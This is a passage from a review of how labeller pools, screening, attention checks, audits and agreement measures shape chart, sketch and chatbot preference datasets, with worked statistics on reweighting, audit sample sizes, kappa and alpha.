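In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) directly tested the effect of the pool's make-up, again on text. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five chatbot responses to prompts about gender on qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. They then fine-tuned separate copies of seven models on ratings from women or men, liberals or conservatives, and White or Black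 participants, with equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison.

Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic responses than those trained on men's, by 0.035 on the paper's scale. Those trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and those trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. All three differences were statistically significant and consistent across the seven models.

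The groups' ratings of the original responses help explain this direction. Conservative and Black participants had rated those responses higher for emotional awareness, and training changes a model little when ratings are already high. Women rated toxicity more strictly than men, and their ratings produced less toxic models.

The results don't establish that one group's ratings make a better model. GPT-4o-mini scored the final responses, and although it agreed with human experts 85% of the time, its scores for emotional awareness may match some groups' judgments more closely than others'. A model tuned on Black participants' ratings might well have scored higher if Black participants had judged it.

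The effects are also modest. Fine-tuning on all labellers' toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between the women's and men's models. Using a majority vote instead of all the ratings reduced that benefit by 0.084, so the treatment of disagreement mattered more than the labellers' gender. Ali and colleagues compared single-group pools, and if the effect grows in proportion to a group's share, going from an even pool to a 90/10 one would produce 40% of the difference they found, or about 0.02 for liberals and conservatives.

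Excluding people can change a pool as much as recruiting them. Ghafouri and colleagues studied a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100, and looked for labellers who gave similar prompts very different scores. Dropping the highly inconsistent labellers flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Labellers who were more consistent than the median gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the rest. Removing the less consistent half would raise the pool's average by only about half that gap, although the abstract presents 13 points as the effect of filtering.

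Filtering may not have revealed the labellers' true opinions. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could explain some of the link between consistency and strictness. If so, the filter partly removes lenient people rather than careless ones. The researchers didn't retrain a model, and they leave open whether filtering would improve one. Harrison and colleagues' steady repeat ratings suggest that the danger may be smaller for charts.

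### The nearest tests on charts and sketches

No published experiment appears to have trained the same chart or sketch model on labels or drawings from different groups of people and compared the results. The closest studies vary something other than the group.

In *Sightation Counts*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used sighted people's preferences to tune models that describe school science diagrams. Thirty sighted people compared and rated model-written descriptions of about 1,000 diagrams, and picked the best sentence in each description. The researchers turned these answers into 16,000 preference pairs. Most pairs compared two versions of the same description, one missing its best sentence and the other missing a different sentence. Eight teachers who were blind or had low vision then rated descriptions from the models before and after tuning.

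Tuning raised the average rating of the smaller of two models by about half a standard deviation, but it lowered the larger model's average by 0.17 standard deviations and its usefulness for answering open-ended questions by 0.74. (The paper's introduction reports an average gain of 1.67 in usefulness for the small model, which doesn't match the paper's detailed results.) Sighted people's preferences can therefore help a weak model serve blind readers, perhaps because both groups dislike poor descriptions, but they didn't reliably help a stronger one.

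Even that is uncertain, because both models learned to imitate descriptions by GPT-4o mini and a much larger Qwen model before the preference training, which could account for some of the change. With only eight raters, one person's taste could also affect the result. A comparison with a model tuned on blind people's preferences would show how much was lost by using sighted labellers, but that comparison is missing.

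In *On Training Sketch Recognizers for New Domains*, Yesilbek and Sezgin (2021) varied the working conditions instead of the people. They adapted a strategy game so that players gave orders by drawing symbols. They collected one set of drawings in a quiet lab-like setting, another from people racing for points, and a third during actual play, when a hidden person recognised the symbols to make the game work.

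Training one neural network on lab drawings instead of drawings from real play lowered its accuracy on drawings from play by 4.8 points, from 88.1% to 83.3%. Yesilbek and Sezgin emphasise the larger gap between that 83.3% and the 91.7% the same lab-trained network scored on other lab drawings, but this exaggerates the loss from using lab data, because the drawings from play were harder for the network anyway. Across all nine methods, the loss was between 4 and 10 points. It was largest for the three that relied on a component trained on the full QuickDraw dataset, so millions of doodles from elsewhere didn't make up for the mismatch. Networks trained on drawings from the race for points, which was meant to imitate the pressure of the game, mostly did no better in real play than networks trained on lab drawings.

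*ChartDesign* (2026) reports a similar loss for charts, though it came from differences between publishers rather than labellers. Training a design model only on charts from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, lowered its performance on charts from another collection by about seven points.

A direct test on sketches would be easy to run with the country labels in the public QuickDraw files. A researcher could train one recogniser on American drawings and another on the same number of Brazilian ones, then test each on drawings from both countries. The test is worthwhile because Pera and colleagues found regional drawing styles. SEVA wouldn't work because Mukherjee and colleagues recruited only English speakers in the United States.

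### Quotas, weights and separate outputs

Quotas are the most dependable remedy because they bring in new people, but they aren't always filled. Ali and colleagues aimed for a balance of gender, age, ethnicity and politics, but still ended up with too few conservatives and older adults.

A representative pool's preferences can also fail to reach the model if the candidate answers are too similar. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences among chatbot answers varied far more than the answers of 21 models did. When a model wrote four candidate answers in the usual way, the set included one that reflected traditional values only 15% of the time. Someone who wanted such an answer usually couldn't choose it, so training on the choices couldn't teach a model to give it. Asking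 the model for four answers with diverse values raised the figure to 60%, and models trained with standard methods then learned the missing preferences much better.

The same could easily happen with charts. If both captions in a pair describe the crash in bus trips, a labeller who would rather read about the slow climb can't record that preference, so it never enters the reward model's training data.

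Developers can reweight data they already have by multiplying each example's contribution to the loss by the group weights described earlier for drawings. If the pool is split 90/10 between groups A and B but the population is split evenly, group A's choices get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and group B's get 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted share for chart X becomes 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50%, and the reward gap falls from 1.05 to zero.

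The price is a larger random error. The effective number of examples is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

which takes 10,000 choices down to 3,600. The number of labellers falls in the same proportion, and that usually hurts more. In a pool of ten with one member from group B, half of the total weight rests on that one person. The table uses the same variances as before and assumes that they apply within each group.

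| Pool | Standard error, unweighted | Standard error, reweighted | Bias above which reweighting reduces total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 from A, 1 from B | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| 180 from A, 20 from B | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Reweighting is worthwhile for almost any bias large enough to matter when there are 200 labellers, but with ten it can easily do more harm than good. Recruiting more people from group B would then be a better use of the money.

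*ChartDesign* offers some evidence for a related method, sampling rare design features more often during training. Without this sampling, accuracy on features such as spacing and patterns was 5 to 10 points lower. Rare features aren't the same as rare labellers, but in both cases ordinary training gives the most weight to whatever is common.

Even with perfect weights, the model still learns one average preference for everybody. In the example, a reweighted model would draw X and Y equally often, so both groups would get the chart they prefer half the time. A model that drew X for group A and Y for group B would satisfy 80% of each group. Developers could train two reward models, or one model with a prefix for each group, like the prefixes for levels in VisText. Each version would then depend on its own group's data, so the smaller group would need enough labellers.

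*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) suggests that separate outputs would often be useful. In the study, 20 people in Malaysia judged chatbot answers to 107 prompts on locally sensitive topics. Each prompt had three answers, and three of the participants judged each set. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were acceptable to a majority, but training towards a single winner would keep only one.

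This is good evidence that the choice of one "best" answer is often arbitrary, but weak evidence that different groups need different answers. The participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted each answer at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more acceptable answers. The result may therefore reflect lenient judges more than differing perspectives. Either way, a chart tool might do well to offer a choice of captions.

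### Can the pool matter if demographics predict so little?

Quotas and weights both depend on a link between people's judgments and traits such as age and gender, but several studies suggest that this link is weak. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) trained models to predict individuals' ratings of toxic comments, and found that adding their demographic details didn't significantly improve the predictions. The fallacy in the title is assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of its members. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which age, gender, location, income, politics and education explained only a limited part of the variation between labellers.

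In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), people chose between actions in everyday scenarios, and their tendencies were similar across all the recorded groups, though the paper recommends a larger and more culturally varied sample. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) reports that a language model's agreement with labellers depended mostly on how much people disagreed about an item, not on their demographics. Ali and colleagues' own data are consistent with this, since women disagreed a great deal with other women, and agreement within their groups was only 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

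The objection holds for individuals, but a weak predictor of individual judgments can still shift an average. Suppose two groups' ratings of a chart differ by 0.4 points on average, with the same variances as before. In an evenly split population, group would explain only about 3% of the variation in ratings, but the average from a pool split 90/10 would be off by 0.16 points. That is about four times the random error of an average from 200 labellers, and roughly equal to the random error from ten. A project with ten labellers should therefore worry about the number of labellers at least as much as about balance, while a project with hundreds would gain more from improving balance.

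Preference training can make a weak effect more visible. Suppose group A prefers X 55% of the time and group B 45%, so that group membership explains 1% of the variation in choices. A pool that is 90% group A and 10% group B then chooses X 54% of the time. With a penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, a model fully tuned on that pool's choices would draw X 83% of the time, whereas an evenly split pool would have left it at 50%.

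The objection is a strong argument against giving demographic groups separate outputs. If one group prefers X 55% of the time and another 45%, giving each group its favourite would satisfy 55% of people instead of 50%. The other 45% would get a chart they didn't prefer because of their age or gender. Letting people say what they want, such as more statistics or less interpretation, avoids guessing from demographics. The case for different defaults is stronger for blind and sighted readers of chart descriptions, whose stated preferences differed sharply, though individual blind readers also wanted different things.

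## Screening labellers and reviewing work during collection

Most projects try to catch bad labels while people are still producing them. A large project may go through eight steps, roughly in this order, though few projects use them all.

| Step | What goes in | Decision | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | A small trial run | Change the task, time or pay | Common misunderstandings | Rare problems |
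| Written guidelines | Rules and worked examples | What counts as an error | Different readings of the task | Mistakes in the rules |
| Qualification test | Applicants' answers or records | Admit or turn away | Lack of skill | Bias from who gets in |
| Training round | Practice work | Start, repeat or leave | Individual misunderstandings | Habits that everyone shares |
| Attention checks and gold items | Questions with known answers | Keep, review or remove a labeller | Carelessness, weak skills | Shared taste |
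| Second review | Finished labels | Keep, correct or reject | Single label errors | Errors the reviewer would also make |
| Expert adjudication | Labels that conflict | A final label | Slips and ambiguous cases | Errors that labellers agree on |
| Final audit | A random sample of finished labels | Release, repair or redo | A high error rate | Pool bias |

*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) recommends labelling data in batches. Someone evaluates each batch, and the team fixes the labels, the instructions or the training before starting the next. An unclear instruction then spoils one batch instead of the whole dataset.

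### Pilots and written guidelines

For VisText, Tang and colleagues ran several pilots to find out how long the task took and set the pay per session accordingly. Pilots expose common problems but often miss rare ones. If an instruction fails on 2% of charts, a pilot with 50 charts has a 36% chance of including none of those charts ($0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$). Pilot participants also tend to come from the same platform as the other labellers, so a bias that the whole pool shares won't stand out.

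Guidelines define what counts as a label error. VisText's instructions gave examples of sentences not to write, including one saying that the cars have between 0 and 50 miles per gallon. That sentence is accurate, but it only repeats the range of the axis. Without the example, some writers would have included such sentences and others wouldn't.

On subjective tasks, guidelines can also bias the data toward somebody's taste. Xie and colleagues gave VisJudge-Bench's raters a description of every score from 1 to 5. For the accuracy of one bar chart, 1 meant major distortions such as a truncated axis, and 5 meant that the bars were strictly proportional to the values. Two people with different tastes could apply those descriptions the same way. But the "design style" score rewards innovation and uniqueness, so a rater who follows the instructions has to mark down a plain, conventional chart even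 if they like it.

Zhang and colleagues took the opposite approach for Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons between chatbot answers by people in five countries. They told labellers to rely only on their own opinions and to ignore what the company might value. That makes sense if the aim is to record how people differ, but it means a reviewer can call almost no choice wrong.

Guidelines should also cover cases where the answer isn't clear. Ahmadzadeh, Adhyapak and colleagues (2025), in *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery*, suggest adding a category such as "uncertain". Without one, they argue, people choose at random or follow their biases, and the resulting errors are very hard to find later. With such a category, a chart labeller who can't tell whether an axis is logarithmic could report the problem instead of guessing. VisJudge-Bench similarly included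 a box where raters could flag answers they were unsure about.

### Who gets through screening and training

Xie and colleagues screened VisJudge-Bench's workers mainly by background and work record. Workers had to be native English speakers aged 20 to 50, with at least a bachelor's degree and a white-collar, creative or IT job. They also needed an approval rate of at least 97% over 100 or more earlier projects.

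The approval rule should keep out many careless people. The age limit is harder to defend, because its stated purpose was a "cognitively active and professionally engaged" pool and plenty of people over 50 are both. The limit probably also affects the scores, at least slightly, since Harrison and colleagues found that older people like visual complexity less than younger people do. Of the 603 workers, 88.7% were in the United States.

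Each task had 15 images with six questions per image, and three people rated every image, which makes 618 tasks for 603 people. Nearly everyone must have done just one task, so no small group could dominate the dataset.

Community Alignment put more effort into training. Every labeller first completed ten practice conversations, and 9.4% of the training tasks were attention tests. Zhang and colleagues removed anyone who failed two or more. They also managed labellers in groups of 500, each from one country and language. A group could start the main work only after it had passed at least 85% of its tests and auditors had rated at least 85% of its written reasons for its choices as medium or high quality.

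A group could reach the 85% threshold even if 20% of its members clicked at random. Each test offered four answers, only one of which was relevant to the request, so a random clicker would pass a quarter of the time. If everyone else passed every test, the group would score 85%. The rule for individuals should catch many random clickers, but perhaps not during training. If the 9.4% refers to whole conversations, the average person saw about one test in ten conversations and so could not have failed two.

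Zhang and colleagues removed more than 350 people during the project for failing several quality or performance checks. The finished dataset has 3,603 labellers, so they removed roughly one person for every ten who stayed.

These checks also affected who could take part. Labellers had to explain their choices in English so that the auditors could read them, even when judging answers in Hindi or Italian. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the preferences may not represent people in places where nobody speaks English. Labellers over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call, and some of their work came in late or incomplete. A second round of recruitment and a balanced subset of 2,215 people reduced the resulting imbalances in age, gender and ethnicity, but still left out people who don't speak English.

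### Attention checks and gold items

In one of Community Alignment's attention tests, the request was for an essay for a school science project. One answer was an essay, and the others were about booking a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. Choosing the essay requires reading but no particular taste. The question is how many such tests a project needs. If someone fails each of $m$ tests with probability $f$, a rule that removes people after two failures will catch them with probability

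$$1 - (1-f)^m - m f (1-f)^{m-1}$$

With three tests, the rule removes 84% of people who click at random ($f = 0.75$) and 0.7% of careful people who fail one test in twenty ($f = 0.05$). With ten tests, it removes nearly all the random clickers but also 8.6% of the careful people. A project that adds tests should therefore raise the number of failures it allows.

Tang and colleagues checked the people writing captions for VisText by asking them to identify the chart type in each of their five tasks. They reviewed the work of anyone who failed more than two of these checks. Most of those people had written valid captions, and the researchers paid them in full.

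When few writers are careless, most of those who fail a check can be expected to be careful, even if the check works. Suppose 5% of writers are careless and fail a check 60% of the time, while the other 95% fail it 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 writers, about 48 careful ones and 30 careless ones would fail. Reading the captions, as Tang and colleagues did, distinguishes the two groups better than rejecting everyone who fails.

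Automatic rejection can also affect later projects. If four employers each reject one of a worker's 100 jobs because of failed checks, the worker's approval rate is 96%, which is too low to qualify for VisJudge-Bench. The captions or ratings in those four jobs might still have been good.

VisJudge-Bench's attention checks asked raters to compare two charts when one was obviously better, such as a clean pie chart and a badly cluttered line chart. Xie and colleagues discarded or further examined the responses of people who failed. This design is slightly riskier than the cruise and essay checks because "better" is partly a matter of taste. It works only if one chart is so much worse that nobody who looked could prefer it.

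Gold items test skill as well as attention. For example, a project could ask labellers for the highest value in a chart and check their answers against the chart's data table. However, a few gold items can't measure a person's accuracy precisely. If someone is right 90% of the time, their score on 20 items has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a score of 80% is weak evidence that they are worse than average. A hundred items would cut the error to 3 points but take up a lot of paid time.

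Gold items work poorly for questions of taste. If the organisers decide which of two good charts is "correct" and remove people who disagree, the remaining labellers will share the organisers' taste. The labels will then look more consistent but represent fewer people's tastes.

### Checking a caption by redrawing the chart

During collection, a second person can review the labellers' work. After training, Zhang and colleagues asked for written reasons for 28% of choices, and removed labellers who repeatedly gave poor reasons or seemed to be pasting them from elsewhere. For drawings and captions, a reviewer can look at the work itself, as in *Drawings of THINGS*. Comparing a detailed chart caption with its chart takes about 145 seconds, according to *ChartCap* (2025), which offers a much faster method.

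Lim, Ahn and Kim collected 565,000 real charts and had models write a caption for each. To check a caption, they had another model write code to draw the chart it described. A person then compared the new chart with the original. People quickly spot differences between two pictures, and each comparison took about 6 seconds. For the 68,000 captions they checked, that comes to roughly 110 hours of work instead of 2,700.

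A wrong caption should produce a chart that doesn't match the original, and so should a vague one, because it gives the model too little information to redraw the chart. In a trial on 100 pairs, every caption that passed was correct, and 90% of the correct captions passed. The other 10% presumably failed because of errors in the code. Losing them matters little when charts are plentiful, and current models should make fewer coding mistakes than the 2024 model used in the trial.

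The method can miss problems even with facts. In arguing for it, Lim and colleagues assume that the person comparing the charts never makes a mistake, but someone who looks for six seconds could easily miss a line that peaks at 0.93 instead of 0.95. The coding model can also hide a gap in the caption by inventing data to fill it, which it did 4% of the time in a separate test with captions from a weaker model.

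Redrawing a chart from its caption can't check the caption's choice of emphasis. Two captions for the bus chart described earlier could give the same figures for the start, the low point and the end, but one might open with the crash and the other with the long recovery. Both would produce the same chart, so both would pass. A false explanation could also pass, because context such as Clare's remark about the council's cuts can't be drawn.

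Yet the check would reject Ben's short caption about the slow climb, because nobody could redraw the whole chart from it. A dataset filtered this way will therefore contain long captions full of numbers, which only some readers want.

A fixed list of what to include for each chart type determines much of what ChartCap's captions emphasize. Captions for line charts must give the extremes, the range and the trend, but only captions for scatter plots and bubble charts must mention anomalies. A person describing a line chart with one strange spike would probably start with the spike, while a model following the list might report it only as the maximum.

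Lim and colleagues had people check only the test set captions, and kept 56,000 of the 68,000. Nobody individually checked the other 509,000 or so captions. In a manual check of 100 samples, the step that extracted each chart's details was 94% accurate, and its mistakes included misread logarithmic scales.

### Reviewing labels that a model suggested

Reviewers increasingly start with a model's answer and decide whether to accept it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works by asking 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly read from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves so that they could control the errors. Seven figures counted towards each person's score, and four of them were wrong.

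People handled about two thirds of the figures correctly, compared with the 43% they would have got by accepting everything, so reviewing helped but missed many errors. They caught 82% of mistyped figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that could not be recognised without applying the written rules. On a chart, reviewers would probably notice Anna's wrong figure for the low point, but would be much less likely to notice a misread logarithmic axis.

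Beck and colleagues also made half the participants type in the right value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. These participants marked fewer figures as wrong, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Beck and colleagues present the missed errors as a warning in their abstract. However, the group's overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for other factors. Asking for corrections is therefore a bad idea mainly when a missed error does more harm than a false alarm.

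Paying a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, perhaps because the bonus was only 75 pence. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did. That result is less certain, since fewer than half of the participants answered the questions about their attitudes, and the researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random. Still, AI enthusiasts may be a poor choice for checking a model's captions.

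On subjective tasks, a model's suggestion can change a labeller's answer without making it wrong. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 crowd workers made more than 7,000 judgments, some of them after seeing a language model's suggestion. The suggestions made workers more confident but not faster. Workers often took the suggestions, and the overall mix of labels moved towards the model's.

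The same labels can then make the model look better than it is. When the researchers scored a model against them, its F1 score (which runs from 0 to 1 and combines missed cases with false alarms) rose by as much as 0.56 for some labels. A chart project could measure this effect by having a random share of its labellers work without suggestions. If they write about a wider range of trends than labellers who saw a model's caption, the suggestions are narrowing the data.

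### Whose taste does a VisJudge-Bench score record?

VisJudge-Bench also gave its final reviewers suggestions, though these came from fixed rules. Xie and colleagues' software first marked a chart as disputed if the standard deviation of its three scores was above 1. It then proposed ways to resolve the dispute:

- If two raters were within 2 points of each other and the third was more than 1.5 points from both, drop the third.
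- If a rater gave the same score on all six qualities, treat the ratings as suspicious.
- If a rater's score for one quality was more than 2 points from the average of the other two, adjust or review that score.

Three visualization experts reviewed all 3,090 samples, starting with the most disputed. They saw the chart, the crowd's scores and the proposals, and could select a proposal, change it or reject it. They discussed the difficult cases until they agreed. About 73% of samples kept all their original ratings. The experts used the rule about identical scores for 7%, the rule about outliers for 4% and the rule about single qualities for 16%.

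The experts applied the rule about identical scores to more than 200 samples and probably dropped some honest ratings. The rule assumes that an honest rater would rarely give a chart six identical scores. This would happen about once in 3,100 charts if the scores were unrelated and each value were equally likely, but the scores are related. A terrible chart may deserve a 1 for everything, and a dull one may deserve six 3s.

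Dropping outliers also changes what the score means. Suppose three quarters of people would give a chart 2 for colour and a quarter would give it 5. The population average is 2.75, and the average of three random raters would match it in the long run. If the outlier is always dropped, the score becomes 2 whenever at least two of the three dislike the chart and 5 otherwise. The long-run average falls to 2.47, because the rule has turned an average into a majority vote. The experts could reject the proposal, but they could not tell from the scores 2, 2 and 5 whether the third rater was careless or liked the colours.

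Xie and colleagues argue that the experts respected differences in taste, because they most often adjusted scores for the more objective qualities. Their figures only weakly support this. The more subjective qualities (design style, composition and colour) received 46% of the adjustments, compared with 50% under an even split. The experts also changed scores for design style slightly more often than scores for how well a chart reveals insights.

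The paper also presents the final scores as representative, because individual raters were closer to them (0.55 to 0.59 points away on average) than to the crowd's own average (0.64 to 0.70). This isn't independent evidence, since the experts saw the crowd's scores and mostly kept them. The method itself also produces some of the improvement. For example, ratings of 2, 2 and 5 are on average 1.33 points from their mean of 3. Dropping the 5 gives a final score of 2, which is on average only 1 point from the three original ratings.

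For most charts, the score averages the judgments of three university-educated people under 51, most of them American, who applied the researchers' definition of good style. For the disputed charts, where taste matters most, it also depends on three experts. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned a model on these scores. On new charts, its predictions had a correlation of 0.687 with the scores, compared with 0.428 for GPT-5. This is good evidence that the model learned the scores, but not that other groups would agree with them. A better test would have been to have three experts score the charts without seeing the crowd's ratings.

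### How many labels an audit needs

A final audit takes a random sample of finished labels and has someone check each one. Suppose the auditor checks $n$ labels and finds no errors. If the true error rate were $p$, the chance of this happening would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still plausible with 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

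Finding no errors in 300 labels puts the error rate below about 1%, and finding none in 100 puts it below about 3%. The same reasoning applies to the trial of ChartCap's checking method, in which no wrong caption passed. Even if all 100 captions had passed, an error rate of up to 3% would still be plausible, or as many as 1,700 wrong captions in the test set of 56,000.

Measuring an error rate takes more work than showing that it is low. To estimate a rate of about $p$ to within a margin $m$, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs roughly

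$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

For a rate of 5% and a margin of one percentage point, the required sample is 1,825 labels. The number is lower when the sample is a large part of the dataset, falling to about 1,590 for VisText's 12,441 captions and about 650 for a batch of 1,000.

This formula is fine for rough planning but unreliable for rates close to zero. If an auditor found no errors, the formula would give an error rate of zero with no margin of error. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, recommend exact intervals instead, which use the actual probability of each possible result. If an auditor finds one error in 50 labels, a rate of 2%, the exact interval runs from 0.05% to almost 11%. For ChartCap's six errors in 100 samples, it runs from about 2% to 13%.

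Often a project only needs to know whether a batch is good enough. Klie and colleagues suggest acceptance sampling, a method borrowed from manufacturing. The project team chooses an acceptable error rate and an unacceptable one, then finds the smallest sample that can distinguish between them. Suppose the team wants to accept at least 95% of batches with 1% errors and at most 10% of batches with 5% errors. For large batches, it can check 132 labels and accept the batch if no more than three are wrong.

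The team could reduce checking further by starting with a smaller sample and taking a second only if the result is unclear. Klie and colleagues found that acceptance sampling needs up to 50% fewer checks than estimating the error rate with comparable guarantees. But the team learns only whether a batch passed, so it can't tell users the error rate.

All these calculations assume that errors are independent. In VisText, each writer produced up to five captions, and someone who misread the axis on one chart may have done the same on the others. A sample of 300 captions from 60 people would then tell us less than one from 300 people. The auditor can also miss errors. If they notice only 70% of them, finding none in 300 labels puts the true rate below about 1.4%, not 1%.

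An audit can check only for errors that the guidelines define, so it won't reveal a trend that all the labellers leave out. Detecting that kind of bias requires comparing the whole set with one written by a different group.

### How often datasets report these checks

The best count of quality management practices is a few years old and covers text datasets, not charts or sketches. In 2023, Klie and colleagues surveyed 591 papers that introduced datasets, 314 of which reported that people had labelled or checked the data. They judged quality management good or excellent in most of these 314, but subpar in 30%. Few papers mentioned a pilot, training for labellers or work in repeated batches. Those that estimated an error rate often used samples too small to support a firm conclusion.

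Some teams may have run pilots without mentioning them, so the survey is a better measure of reporting than of practice. The difference matters less to someone choosing a dataset, who can't rely on a check that nobody described. Ahmadzadeh and colleagues made a similar complaint about image datasets in 2025, writing that papers tend to focus on what model developers need and contain little about how people did the labelling.

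VisJudge-Bench and Community Alignment are much more open. Both papers include their rules for removing people or ratings, and Zhang and colleagues also describe how their English requirement and difficult software skewed the pool. Two careful projects aren't enough to show that reporting has improved in general, but their detail lets readers work out whom the checks excluded.

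## Measuring agreement and combining several people's labels

An auditor has to know which labels are right. Many projects use an easier check that needs no answer key. Two or more people label the same examples, and the project's staff measure how often the labels match. The staff then have to decide what to do with the examples where the labels differ.

### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is the share of examples to which two labellers give the same label. With more than two labellers, it is the average over all pairs. High raw agreement means little when one label is much more common than the others. For example, the reviewers for Drawings of THINGS rejected only about 4% of the sketches. Two people who each accepted a random 96% of the sketches would agree on about 92% of them.

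Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is raw agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance if the two people assigned labels at random but each used every label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A related measure, Fleiss's kappa, covers more than two people.

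Suppose two reviewers agree on 85% of sketches, and each calls 90% of them valid. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. Kappa is low despite the 85% agreement because the reviewers mostly disagree about which sketches to reject. Out of 1,000 sketches, both accept 825 and both reject 25, and each rejects another 75 that the other accepts. When one reviewer rejects a sketch, the other also rejects it only a quarter of the time, which matters if the purpose of the review is to find bad sketches.

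Some researchers avoid kappa when labels are this unbalanced. *DialToM* (2026), which introduces a set of questions about conversations, reports Gwet's AC1 for that reason. AC1 estimates chance agreement differently. For these two reviewers, the estimate is 18% instead of 82%, which gives a score of 0.82, compared with a kappa of 0.17. Because the same labels can produce such different scores, readers need the counts as well.

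Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of labellers, tolerates missing labels and can take account of how far apart two ratings are:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For ratings on a scale, $D_o$ is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the dataset. Say two people rate three charts, giving 1 and 2 to the first, 3 and 3 to the second, and 5 and 4 to the third. Then $D_o$ is 0.67, $D_e$ is 4 and alpha is 0.83. If the analyst treats the five scores as unrelated categories, so that 1 and 2 count as just as different as 1 and 5, alpha falls to 0.29.

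*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) cites a count of 22 published agreement measures, many of them mathematically equivalent. It found no settled threshold for a good score. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to these measures, recommends choosing one that fits the task's design and reporting how unbalanced the labels are, how many are missing and how uncertain the score is.

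### Why people can agree and still be wrong

All these measures compare labellers with each other, so they measure consistency, not correctness. If every labeller reads a logarithmic axis as linear, they will agree perfectly on the wrong values, and kappa will be 1. *MAPLE* (2026), which describes a collection of medical trial summaries, therefore reports agreement alongside a separate review of whether the labels are faithful to the text. Its kappa was at least 0.93 for details that labellers could copy almost word for word, such as a trial's funding, but 0.44 for identifying the treatment a new drug was compared with, which was sometimes unclear in the trial itself.

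A uniform pool raises agreement without making anyone more accurate. In the earlier example, group A prefers chart X 80% of the time and group B 20%. Two people from the same group agree on 68% of their choices, and two people from different groups on 32%. Average agreement is therefore 50% in an evenly split pool, 62% in a pool that is 90% group A, and 68% in a pool that excludes group B.

Real scores can vary even more than this. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), labellers looked for arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion. Alpha ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 across batches with the same guidelines, mainly because different people had labelled them. The high-scoring batches may have better labels, or their labellers may just think alike.

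It is harder to tell which people think alike. Nationality alone was a poor guide in *Is a picture of a bird a bird* (Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo, 2023), which had 41 people in three countries judge whether labels such as "bird" fitted particular photographs. The Indian and American raters each agreed among themselves more than the raters did overall (alpha of 0.57 and 0.53, against 0.47), but the five Canadians agreed less (0.38). Agreement between Indians and Americans, on a separate measure, was 0.54, about the same as agreement among the Americans.

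Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. Most of those who had managed one tried to reach high agreement, partly because they felt outsiders wouldn't accept their labels without it, although several said it doesn't guarantee correct labels. One interviewee had labelled trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. When interruptions broke up a remark, her team couldn't agree whether to count it once or three times, so they labelled longer passages instead to increase agreement. Their labels then no longer recorded how often a remark was repeated, which may affect how a jury hears it. A chart project would make a similar trade if it gave each caption one semantic level because its labellers couldn't agree where statements began and ended. The interviewees were all researchers in North America, so the study can't show how common such decisions are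 in commercial labelling.

Dropping dissenting labellers or labels raises kappa and alpha, so a team that has to report a high score has a reason to drop them. In *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers on data labelling, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) write that a high score requires a project to eliminate dissent. That is too strong, because clearer instructions can also raise agreement, and some questions are easy.

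### Five reasons for disagreement

Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. Harvey and colleagues distinguish five causes of problems in labelled data, each with its own remedy. The examples here are hypothetical.

| Source | Chart or sketch example | Remedies Harvey and colleagues suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Error: the labeller didn't follow the instructions | Anna writes 2.1 million for a low of 1.2 million | Retrain, give feedback or remove the labeller |
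| Ambiguity: the instructions leave something out | Nobody has said whether a drawing of a handset alone counts as a "phone" | Clearer instructions or categories |
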